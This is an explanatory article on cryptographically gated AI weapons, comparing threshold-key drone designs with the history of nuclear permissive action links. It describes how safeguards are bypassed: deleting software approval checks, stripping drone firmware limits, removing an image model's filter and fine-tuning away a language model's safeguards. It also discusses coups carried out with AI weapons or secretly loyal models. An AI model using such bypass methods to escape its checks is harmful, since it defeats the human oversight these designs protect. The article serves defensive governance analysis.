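# Quorum-gated AI weapons: threshold keys, encrypted model weights and jointly signed firmware

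## What a quorum-gated weapon is

A quorum-gated weapon is an armed or police system, run by artificial intelligence, that cannot work until a fixed number of independent people or institutions jointly release a cryptographic key or signature. The idea comes from nuclear command, where no missile crew can launch alone, and from threshold cryptography, which splits one key among several parties. Many weapons have approval procedures, but a quorum-gated weapon cannot act if the procedure is skipped.

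In a hypothetical force of 1,000 armed drones, each drone carries the same 14-gigabyte AI model, which engineers train in one data centre. At least five of seven key holders, all separate from the commander who flies the drones, must agree before the drones can use the model. The key holders might include a defence ministry, a parliamentary committee and a high court. Cryptographers call this a k-of-n rule, here 5-of-7. Four holders acting together can't unlock the model. A mission can still go ahead if two holders are out of reach, but any three can block it by refusing.

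The model is a long list of numbers called weights, which the engineers set by training. At two bytes per weight, 14 gigabytes holds about seven billion of them. To run the model, a chip on the drone loads the weights into memory and combines them with incoming data, such as camera frames, to produce an output, such as a steering command or a label on a possible target. Anyone with readable weights and a suitable chip can do this, so restricting the model's use requires a lock on the weights or in the chip.

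### One approved mission

Each drone stores its weights in encrypted form, scrambled with a long random number called the data key. Without this key, the file is in practice indistinguishable from noise. A second layer of encryption protects the data key using a public key and a private key. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. The seven holders each have one share of the private key, and nobody has the whole key.

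Suppose the commander wants 40 drones for six hours over a border district. Staff officers write an order naming the drones, the area, the hours and the model version. They compute the order's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send both to the seven holders. Each holder recomputes the hash to confirm that all seven are judging the same text. Five approve the order and two decline.

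Each of the five then uses a share to compute a partial result from the encrypted data key, and sends it to the 40 drones. Four partial results reveal nothing. With five, a protected area of the drone's chip can work out the data key, decrypt the weights into memory, check their hash against the version named in the order and start the model. When the drone powers down, its memory empties and only the scrambled copy remains. (Nothing in this bare version stops the staff from saving the five partial results and using them again tomorrow. A working design has to close that hole.)

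### Deleting the approval step

Now suppose the commander would rather not ask.

In one version of the force, approval is a software check. The weights are stored unencrypted on every drone, and the control program starts the model if it counts at least five valid approvals. A technician who changes the five to a zero and copies the altered program onto 1,000 drones can launch the force without approval. Even if the approvals are cryptographically flawless, they can't prevent this, because the model can run without any information from them.

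In the other version the weights are encrypted. The technician can make the same edit, but the drone then loads 14 gigabytes of noise because the commander lacks the decryption key. Changing the program cannot produce the key, and guessing it is hopeless because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. An approval step of this kind is a load-bearing check, meaning that whoever removes it also removes the capability.

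Drone users remove software limits on a large scale. Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* describes "1001", a modified firmware for drones made by the Chinese company DJI. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware.) A Russian volunteer group released 1001 in 2023. It removes the no-fly zones and the height and distance limits, and it turns off the signal that identifies the drone to detectors. DJI's limits could be removed because the drones didn't need them to fly. The network that installs 1001 claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end of May 2025, though at least one analyst had called an earlier figure unverifiable.

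The same group controlled its own firmware more tightly, installing it only from special laptops at designated service centres. When attackers broke into its servers in 2025, the group told hundreds of centres to stop installing it, which by Shakirov's estimate delayed 500 to 560 conversions a day. Withholding a necessary component worked where a built-in rule had failed, at least until somebody leaked a copy, and there were occasional reports of leaks.

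Some published safeguards for armed or hazardous machines are closer to the kind an owner can delete. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a gate for robots steered by language models, which verifies several supervisors' approvals before a high-risk action. Much of its advice also applies to the drone force. An approval should name the exact robot, mission version, scope and expiry. Waiting for people to answer will probably be the slow part, since checking r signatures takes only r times as long as checking one. But the gate sits between a working model and the robot's actions, so an owner who can reprogram the robot to bypass the gate still has a working model.

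Such gates control what the Modern War Institute calls a weapon's "permission state", the set of actions its software may execute without fresh human input. Adversaries can target it through electronic warfare, but the concern here is that the weapon's owner can also change it. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human authority should be built into the system's design, so that a model's output cannot directly trigger force. That is a better standard than merely having a person somewhere in the loop, but it doesn't protect anyone from the people entitled to change the design unless changing it would make the weapon unusable to them.

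A lock can also fail even when the model seems to depend on it. Hardware-locked models are neural networks altered so that they give correct answers only on a device holding a secret key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) describes how later researchers recovered information about the key from one such model by studying its architecture and weights and querying it for output scores, without reading the key itself. Properly encrypted weights should not leak information about their key while they are in storage.

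The definition is also limited because encryption protects only one particular model. If the commander can get another that flies the drones well enough, the holders' refusal has very little effect.

### Locking the weights or locking the chip

The mission above used threshold decryption, in which the quorum unscrambles something. The other kind of gate uses a threshold signature. A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. In a threshold signature, a quorum must compute that number together.

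*Thetacrypt* (2025) describes a software service that offers both techniques. It defines a threshold scheme as one in which at least t+1 of n parties must take part, so t is 4 in a 5-of-7 scheme. The US standards agency NIST is standardising such protocols, and some cryptocurrency owners already use them. *SoK* (2024), a security review of cryptocurrency wallets, describes wallets whose owners can spend only when enough key holders collaborate. The holders jointly produce a single signature that looks like any other to outsiders.

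To put a signing gate on the drones, the manufacturer builds the quorum's public key into each chip, which then runs only firmware the quorum has signed. The chip may also require a licence, a signed permission that expires after, say, a week, and stop or slow down without a new one. The weights can stay readable. If the technician deletes the approval step from the firmware, the altered version no longer matches its signature and the chip will not start it.

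Jointly signed firmware still relies on a check, but the chip performs it, which makes it harder to reach. Somebody who can alter the chip, or replace it with one that doesn't require a signature, can run firmware that the quorum never signed. Signing is therefore only as strong as the hardware's resistance to tampering by its owner. Encrypted weights are stronger in this respect because, before the first mission, the drone contains no data key for a commander to find, even by taking it apart completely.

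After the first mission, however, readable weights have been in the memory of 40 drones, and one successful copy permanently defeats the decryption gate for that model. A licence has to be renewed, so if three holders become alarmed in the second month of a campaign, they can withhold the next signature and stop drones that have already flown fifty missions. A chip-level gate can also block unapproved models, which encrypting one model cannot do. A serious design would probably use both.

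### Why anyone would want this

Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can permit the same kind of disobedience. A machine's builders decide whether it can refuse.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Anyone seizing power by force has so far needed soldiers to cooperate, or at least to stay in barracks. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Replacing soldiers with machines that obey one person would remove that obstacle. Replacing only some of the soldiers could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces could not intervene. The procurement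 need not look sinister, because a head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to want the machines to obey. In a crisis, the builders may never decide what the machines should do when an order conflicts with the law.

Forethought suggests two ways to spread control over AI weapons. The first keeps the ordinary hierarchy but has junior officers each command a few autonomous weapons, so a general still needs their cooperation. In the second, orders to a large group of weapons take effect only after several people approve them. Larger changes of objective need more approvers, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders. The second proposal contains the main political idea behind a quorum gate, but it does not specify a cryptographic lock. Forethought also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. One way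 to address this is to build in a check that the weapons cannot work without.

A quorum protects against only some of the coups that Forethought describes. Besides those made possible by a bad command structure, there are coups by hackers, by developers who have built a secret loyalty into the model, and by people who secretly build a new force. A quorum helps against hackers as long as the drones are locked. It does not help against a secret loyalty once five honest holders have approved the mission, or against drones built without the lock. The argument also depends on AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared, and the coups that use military AI mostly depend on fully autonomous weapons being widely deployed.

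Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those systems has de facto control of the country. The point appears in a footnote because their paper, *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (proposed on-chip processors that enforce agreed rules), is about agreements between states. They add that strong hardware guarantees might also be valuable at home for keeping the military under democratic, civilian control.

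Training the model to refuse illegal orders would be worth doing, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had worked. An auditor has a better chance of establishing who holds seven key shares. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares checking a model's behavior with enforcing missile treaties, under which inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one by its neutron readings. Weights give no comparable outward sign of which launch orders a model will refuse.

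Rules and contracts are the other alternative. US policy, as The Cipher Brief quotes it, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement sets no minimum number of people, so a single willing commander could satisfy it. Suppliers can also set their own conditions. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026.

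A quorum is still a weak substitute for soldiers' consciences. A soldier can refuse at the last moment, on seeing the crowd, while the key holders decide beforehand from a written order. There are also only seven key holders, where there might have been thousands of soldiers, and someone who wants to misuse the drones needs to persuade, threaten or replace only five of them.

### Whether such weapons exist

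A short search of public sources found no fielded AI weapon with quorum-locked weights or firmware. This is weak evidence that none exists, since militaries rarely publicise their locks, but the locks they do describe have other purposes. RBC-Ukraine reports that the TFL-1, an AI targeting module that costs $50 to $100 and is used by around 20 Ukrainian brigades, will not work on Russian drones even if Russian troops capture it. US weapon programmes have a standing anti-tamper policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5200.47E* (2015). Such protections are meant to keep technology from an enemy, whereas a quorum gate has to hold against the weapon's own commander.

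The nearest fielded quorum is nuclear. To launch a Minuteman III, the US land-based missile, two separate crews must each send a "launch vote", as Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, explains. Within each two-person crew, the officers turn a key and three switches simultaneously. Codes come on top of the votes: Air Force Global Strike Command describes a series of them that the launch centre and the missile site must verify in sequence. (Coded locks inside US nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are a related precedent.)

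The Minuteman quorum is meant to ensure that crews carry out the president's orders and don't launch without them. No crew can launch on its own, but several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch, and an aircraft can launch the missiles if every crew on the ground is compromised. The Air Force also screens out people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. This makes the system a poor model for a constitutional check, which would need to let crews block a president's order. It does show that a military will accept a multi-party launch mechanism on its most important weapons, provided that refusal is easy to overcome.

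Several proposals resemble the drone force's gate. "Model locking", described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), is the closest to threshold decryption. Chips encrypt the weights during training, and the model can't be used outside authorised settings unless an oversight body grants a key. If five of seven key holders took that body's place, the result would be the example force. The proposal presents locking as a way to delay or gate deployment, not as a complete safeguard.

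The closest proposal to the signing gate is Aarne and Petrie's scheme of jointly signed, expiring firmware, with operating licences as a further option. They had mainly data centres in mind and call binding guarantees for military systems such as drones "still quite speculative". One question they leave open is how to stop an army from replacing the restricted chip with an unrestricted one when war breaks out.

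*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses a broader term, "shared model governance", which it defines as an arrangement where training or running a model requires the agreement of all parties (n-of-n). The paper discusses dividing the weights among the parties, which few researchers have explored, and computing on numbers that stay encrypted or split throughout, which is about 100 times slower. That slowdown would take a drone from 20 camera frames a second to one every five seconds. The paper also considers enclaves, the protected chip areas that the example mission relies on, and calls that approach hypothetical at present.

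Papers on commercial engineering already describe most of the parts of a quorum gate, but in these designs a single company holds the key. In *Tessera* (2026), a design for running encrypted models on small devices, the developer encrypts each model under its own 256-bit key and then encrypts that key to one device's public key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) adds a licensing server, which checks a device's identity before sending it a decryption key that no other device can use. Both designs protect the vendor's property from the customer. To turn either into a quorum gate, engineers would have to take the key away from the vendor as well.

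## Learning from permissive action links in US nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links (PALs), so that having a weapon would not be enough to use it. A quorum gate has the same purpose. Much of the engineering is still secret, but the public record covers why the government wanted the locks, who held the codes and how long installation took.

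### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

In the 1950s the United States doubted that NATO could stop a Soviet armoured invasion with conventional forces, so it put nuclear weapons in Western Europe, many of them on allies' aircraft and missiles. US law required American custody of these weapons until war began. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured 15 nuclear sites in eight countries to see how custody worked in practice.

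At a German airfield, the visiting committee found a plane ready to take off with usable nuclear weapons and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb. The committee called such custody "fictional" and proposed new ways of arming and disarming the weapons.

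Agnew took an early lock to a closed hearing in Washington. Two custodians would connect a decoder to the weapon by cable and dial a four-digit code, of which each knew only two digits. The switch inside then took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock. Splitting the digits is a crude early form of splitting a key into shares, but unlike the drone force's key shares, each half of the code narrows the search for the whole. A custodian who knows two digits has 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000, which would take about four hours at most if a wrong code took as long as a right one.

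Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, recalls that Congress also worried about France, which it thought unstable, and that one French nuclear test was carried out to destroy a bomb before rebel generals in Algeria could get hold of it. The Soviet Union was alarmed at any German access to nuclear weapons less than 20 years after the Second World War.

Kennedy stopped dispersing nuclear weapons to allies and commissioned studies. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a 6 April 1961 order on securing the weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. A year later his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent him five options. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. Locking every weapon assigned to allied forces would cost $10.2 million. For $23.4 million, the government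 could also lock the weapons of US forces committed to NATO, including those on carrier aircraft in European waters. Kennedy chose this last option, the largest, on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962). Wiesner estimated that installation would finish in August 1964.

Wiesner's memo to Kennedy set out four purposes for a lock, in rising order of technical difficulty:

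- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control
- preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

He thought the existing equipment could not fully achieve the last item on the list, which would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. The list does not include misuse of the weapons by a president.

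Bellovin argues that PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers, since Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept a lock to restrain his own generals. He is probably right about the politics, but Wiesner did list American troops among the risks, and Kennedy agreed to more than double the cost so that their weapons would be locked too.

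### What changed the military's mind

All the services opposed the locks, as did the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of NATO and of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles. According to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), they objected because officers resented the idea that the country couldn't trust them and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The fear about reliability reflects the always/never dilemma, in which a nuclear weapon should always work when properly ordered and never otherwise, but a measure that helps with one usually hurts the other. The Joint Chiefs put readiness first and considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already.

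Wiesner replied that the device was too simple to make a weapon less reliable. The weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive, but he regarded that as a problem of communications and management. Commanders could keep the number at any level of command, and in an emergency they could even give it to the American custodian next to the weapon, which would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before the lock. This flexibility made the lock easier to accept, but it also meant that the lock would restrain the forces only as long as their superiors wanted it to.

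Even the name was a concession. The engineers had called the device a "Prescribed Action Link" (Bellovin has "Prohibited"), and "Permissive" sounded friendlier.

The generals finally accepted the locks because of a military advantage. They wanted tactical nuclear weapons close to the West German border, but Soviet forces might overrun the weapons there early in a war, or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission. The locks let commanders send the weapons forward and keep control of them. By March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) had given the programme top priority.

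Anyone proposing a quorum gate could try the same argument. An air force that would oppose a lock restricting its own use of drones might welcome one that makes a captured drone worthless. But this argument doesn't justify a quorum, because a lock against capture needs only one key holder, and the air force would gladly hold the key itself.

### From three digits to twelve

The military sorted PALs into categories, shortened to CAT. Published descriptions disagree on some details, but the sequence is roughly this:

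| Lock | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Blocked access to a part or circuit needed for arming; two people could each hold half of a four-digit code |
| CAT A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; crews plugged in a portable device to enter the code |
| CAT B | Up to 6 digits | Operation from an aircraft cockpit; crews could check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited the number of tries |
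| CAT C | 6 digits | Limited tries |
| CAT D | 6 digits | Separate codes for groups of weapons, training, disarming and disabling |
| CAT F | 12 digits | Similar to CAT D, with a longer code |

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) points out that CAT A locks allowed unlimited attempts. A rogue officer would not have had time to try all 10,000 combinations, but a thief who had taken the weapon would. Later locks shut down or disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a weapon allowed ten guesses, for example, a thief would have one chance in 100,000 of guessing a six-digit code.

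Such short codes were good enough for bombs because a bomb can count wrong guesses. A designer should not copy them for encrypted weights, because a file has no way to count guesses. Twelve digits allow a trillion codes, equivalent to about 40 bits. Someone who had copied the encrypted weights from a captured drone could test a million codes a second on another computer and try them all in under 12 days. The drone force's data key is 256 bits long because it has to withstand unlimited guessing.

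The other functions carry over better. Changing the code, or rekeying, keeps a leak from compromising a weapon forever. Group codes let a commander unlock one set of weapons with a single transmission while the rest stay locked, as in the mission that used 40 of the 1,000 drones. A training code makes the weapon respond as if armed without arming it. Key holders would need something similar, or every rehearsal would produce a working key. Crews can also send a command to disable the weapon before an enemy reaches it, in some models from a distance.

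In Elliott's list of the 2005 stockpile, the bombs for fighter aircraft had CAT F locks, while those for the long-range B-2 bomber had the older CAT D. That would fit the programme's original purpose, since fighter bombs are the most likely to be at allied bases.

How PALs work inside is not public. Bellovin guesses that a PAL either uses switches to interrupt the power that the detonators need, or that the weapon stores essential timing data or program code in encrypted form, which the PAL code decrypts. Only the encrypted design would be a check that the weapon cannot work without, like the one on the drones, since a thief might bypass a switch. The evidence favours switches. A declassified memo of January 1961 describes the prototype as a coded switch that interrupts the arming circuits, and Bellovin found no published support for encrypted timing. He concluded that he still knew nothing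 definite about how PALs work.

PALs may also have contributed to the development of public-key cryptography, on which quorum gates depend. Bellovin heard a retired chief cryptographer of the US National Security Agency (NSA) say that Kennedy's order was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s, though the order doesn't mention it. Bellovin hypothesizes that the need to prove who had sent an arming code led the agency to digital signatures. The PALs probably didn't use public-key methods, because their codes are too short. Engineers built a public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it.

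### The enabling code, the order and the launch code

The term "the nuclear codes" covers more than one set of codes. A PAL code enables a weapon by opening the weapon's own lock. Entering the correct code does not show that a person has permission to do so.

Crews receive permission in an authorising message. The president or a military aide carries a card that the president uses to prove his or her identity to the Pentagon's command centre, which then sends the order to the crews. According to Bellovin, the briefcase that accompanies the president, nicknamed the football, also contains authorisation codes but no PAL codes.

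Launch-control codes unlock the missile or aircraft that carries the weapon. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that the military unlocks the PALs on land-based and submarine missiles before it mounts the warheads. The PAL therefore protects a missile warhead in storage and transit but has no role in a launch. When an order arrives, the crew compares the order's codes with those in a safe to confirm that the order is genuine. The crew also needs an unlock code, sent with the order, to arm and fire the missiles. When the B-1 bomber still carried nuclear weapons, ground staff had to unlock the PALs before take-off, and the crew needed a further code for the aircraft's own switch before it could release a bomb.

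Because these codes are kept apart, an officer who holds an enabling code can unlock a bomb that nobody has authorised him to use. In the drone force, each holder should approve an order and release their partial result in a single act, so that no working key exists without an approved order.

Permission to launch is also hard to take back once the codes have been sent. For a limited strike, the president can send a selective code that unlocks only certain missiles for certain targets. But a president who fears losing contact has good reason to authorise back-up strikes as well, or to release a universal code that unlocks everything. Crews would then be able to launch strikes that the president had not ordered. Blair and colleagues estimate that changing the codes would often take a full day at a missile base, and that some submarines might need days or weeks just to return to port. Changing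 codes on land has since become easier. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* describes a yearly Minuteman code change that crews carried out from their launch centres, without sending maintenance teams to every silo.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about PALs concerns locks on Minuteman missiles that were probably not PALs. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) drew on his time as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s to report that SAC had set the locks to 00000000, and that the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digit had been dialled in. SAC was less worried about an unauthorised launch than about a lock interfering with an authorised one. Robert McNamara, who believed he had ensured as defence secretary that the missiles had proper locks, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". Blair dated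 the real activation of the locks to 1977.

Bellovin objected that Blair had confused a PAL, which is part of the bomb, with a system that controls the launch vehicle. A thief who took the warhead off the missile would not need the launch code. Two other sources also suggest that the code was not a PAL. Elliott notes that an eight-digit code fits none of the usual PAL categories, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on PALs for the missile until a feasibility report was ready. Bellovin didn't dispute that the code was all zeros, which he found unsurprising given how much the Pentagon worried that a malfunction would stop it from using its weapons.

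The Air Force did dispute them. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story and was flatly told that no one had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In the June 1973 manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist goes to the enable switch with no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds that step. According to SAC's official history, SAC wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, so in 1977 it removed the enabling code from the launch centre and arranged for the code to arrive with the launch order. Blair says the underlying aim was to save money by employing fewer crews.

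Blair has the stronger argument. The phrase "under normal conditions" might mean that crews would have dialled a different number in wartime, but then the checklist should have told them to. The digits hardly matter, because by SAC's own account the code was in the launch centre until 1977, and a code in the same room as the crew offers no protection against the crew, even if it is hard to guess. The remaining safeguards were procedure and the need for launch votes from two crews.

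Even with flawless cryptography, a quorum gate could fail in the same way as a lock set to all zeros. If any five of seven shares unlock the weapons, and a drone squadron keeps five in its own safe in case the holders are hard to reach, the squadron can unlock the weapons without anyone else's approval.

### What the locks achieved

PALs let the United States keep nuclear weapons near the front and on allied bases without relying on a sentry, as the generals had hoped. No one has ever used an American nuclear weapon without authority, but this is weak evidence that the locks work because it was also true before 1962.

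Installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In 1974, ten years after Wiesner's completion date, a conflict broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, and the US defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of those weapons. The military took two more years to finish installing the locks. In 1981, about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks. A drone force that locks its aircraft in batches would have the same problem, because someone planning to misuse the drones would choose the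 unlocked ones.

The Navy did not put PALs on most of its weapons at sea, because an enemy was unlikely to capture them, no foreign troops had custody of them, and a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio. Bellovin puts the slowest link at one bit a minute. At that rate, a twelve-digit code would take 40 minutes to arrive and a 256-bit key more than four hours. The Navy relied instead on launch procedures that needed most of the crew. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, finds that submarine crews were technically able to launch without outside contact until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to their missiles. Any quorum gate needs a plan for drones that jamming has cut off from the key holders, and the Navy's experience suggests that users will press for an exemption.

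The codes were also fairly widespread. Bellovin reports that air bases held PAL codes in encrypted form. Codes held in too many places may leak, but if only one or two places hold them, an enemy could make the whole arsenal useless by destroying those places.

Presidents also delegated the authority to use the weapons. Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission in 1956, and in 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. Knight-Boyle traces the last known permission of this kind to 1992. A PAL could not stop a commander who had both the code and the president's advance permission.

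Elliott adds that the locks encouraged the spread of the weapons. A government that trusts its locks will put bombs in places where it would otherwise not risk them. A quorum gate might likewise encourage the spread of armed drones, by leading a parliament to approve a fleet it would have refused without the gate.

### Central control without a veto

PALs strengthened the president's control over the weapons and gave no other institution a veto. As Knight-Boyle explains, the president can order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone or obtaining approval, even if every adviser objects. The codes to enable and launch a Minuteman III come from the NSA and US Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Both belong to the executive branch, and their job is to make an authorised launch possible. Splitting a code between two custodians can stop either from acting alone,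 but both still answer to the same commander.

Congress had pressed for the locks but took no share of the codes. The Joint Committee even criticised the arrangement that most resembled a shared veto, the two-key control of Thor missile warheads in Britain, saying it diluted American custody.

The Soviet Union came a little closer to a quorum of institutions. It declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971 and, by Bellovin's account, relied on three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer. All three answered to the Communist Party leadership, so this arrangement did not constrain the leaders either.

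The US government's choice of a single decision-maker was political. Bellovin notes that cryptographers have many ways of sharing control, and in principle the government could have given shares of its codes to Congress or the courts. It kept sole presidential authority during the Cold War mainly because, as Knight-Boyle recounts, officials thought the president had to be able to answer a surprise Soviet attack within minutes. That argument is much weaker for a six-hour drone mission over a border district, which staff officers can usually plan a day ahead.

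## Building the lock so that bypassing it disables the weapon

An attacker can defeat a lock by picking it or bypassing it, as Peter Stein and Peter Feaver explained in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987). With a permissive action link (PAL), picking means finding the code and bypassing means wiring around the switch. Longer codes and limits on the number of tries help only against picking. If PALs are switches that interrupt the arming circuits, as the evidence suggests, their designers also had to stop people from wiring around them.

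### Locks that break the weapon

At first, the designers put the switch out of reach. In the January 1961 prototype it was deep inside the bomb, so a thief would have had to take the bomb apart and reassemble it to bypass the switch. Engineers at Sandia and Los Alamos, two US weapons laboratories, also disguised the switch so that nobody could tell its purpose without the weapon's manual. These measures would slow a thief down but not stop one who had the right drawings and enough time.

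In 1961, scientists at a third laboratory, Livermore, gave up on an indestructible lock and looked for a way to make the weapon useless to anyone who interfered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and later PALs (categories D and F) use the method. After too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass, the weapon stops working and has to go back to the factory for reassembly. In some newer designs, a protective skin surrounds the PAL or the whole weapon, and breaking through the skin automatically disables the weapon. A lock set so deep in a device that removing it breaks the device is called an integral lock.

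One weapons designer said that getting past a PAL should be as hard as removing a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Stein and Feaver reported the belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory would fail. In 1976, Admiral Gerald Miller had told Congress more cautiously that PALs were meant to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorised detonation.

An enemy may also be able to disable a weapon by triggering its lock. The protective skin reacts to X-rays, for example, because a thief might use them to look inside. But a nuclear explosion gives off much of its energy as X-rays, and planners have considered using them against incoming warheads. The skin has to respond to a thief's X-ray machine without letting a distant explosion disable the weapon, which is the always/never dilemma again. Drones that erase their keys at the first sign of tampering would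 have the same weakness if an enemy learned to fake the signs.

### Strong links, weak links and accidents

Nuclear weapons also contain parts that stop them from going off by accident. Cases and barriers surround the electrical components needed for detonation, forming an exclusion region that stray power from a fire or crash should not be able to enter. Power can enter only through small openings, and a strong link blocks each one until it receives a specific signal. The weapon can't arm until two strong links have operated. One needs an input from the operator, and the other needs sensors to detect a proper flight, which for a missile warhead means high acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration.

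A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that is designed to fail early in an accident. A common example is a capacitor whose components melt at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, they should melt before the strong links fail, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

According to the physicist Sidney Drell, tests and analysis give confidence that a single strong link will fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. The safety requirement is less than one in a million, so designers use two links, for a combined risk of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000. This calculation holds only if the links fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that defeats both links, such as a crash that tears open the barrier around them, both will fail in about one accident in 10,000, which is 100 times the permitted risk. Even if only one failure in a thousand has a shared cause,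 the risk doubles to about two in a million. One accident can affect several safety devices. When a B-52 bomber crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the impact triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its two nuclear bombs.

Strong and weak links guard against accidents, while PALs guard against adversaries. The signal that operates a strong link is usually unclassified, so a thief could look it up. Its designers only had to choose a pattern that a short circuit was unlikely to produce. The flight sensors would hinder a thief who had only the warhead, but not one who also had the missile. The one-in-a-thousand figure doesn't apply to adversaries either, since someone who has learned to defeat a link can do it every time.

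The drone force's designers should be just as careful about multiplying probabilities. Two approval checks in the same control program offer little more protection than one, because a technician who can edit one can edit the other. The drones' closest equivalent to a weak link is memory that loses the data key when the power fails, so a crashed drone ends up locked. This helps against an enemy who salvages the wreck, but it doesn't stop a commander who keeps the power on, because the key stays in memory.

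### Checks in code and trained refusals

The weakest way to tie an AI model to its approval step is a check in code, such as the one the technician disabled by changing a five to a zero. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) notes that digital signatures have the same weakness, because anyone who has the program can cut out the line that verifies them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, came with a filter for offensive pictures, and users shared a tutorial on removing it "in 5 seconds" (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Destructing Models*).

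Cheng and colleagues want the check to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would take as much work as retraining the model. They also prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved use, because enough approved answers would let the attacker train a copy without breaking the lock. In their analysis, halving the copy's permitted error, measured as the average squared difference from the original, takes about four times as many answers. If 40 of the drones each process 20 camera frames a second for six hours, and the commander's staff record each frame with the resulting command, a single approved mission yields about 17 million examples. The useful number is far smaller, because successive frames look much alike.

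Training the model to refuse is a little stronger, since there is no line of code to delete. The engineers might, for example, train the drones' model to give no steering commands unless its input includes a sign of approval. But anyone who has the weights can change them by fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain intact, and that more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

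### Models that are meant to self-destruct

Henderson and colleagues proposed an equivalent of Livermore's approach, a model that becomes useless if somebody retrains it for a harmful task. During training, their method repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the starting weights so that the attack works poorly but the model can still do the permitted task. They tried this on a very small language model reading biographies from which they had removed gendered pronouns. The model was supposed to identify people's professions but resist learning to identify their gender. Attackers who tried 50 fine-tuning set-ups did about as well as if they had started from random weights. The researchers warned against over-confidence and expected attackers to find ways around some of these techniques.

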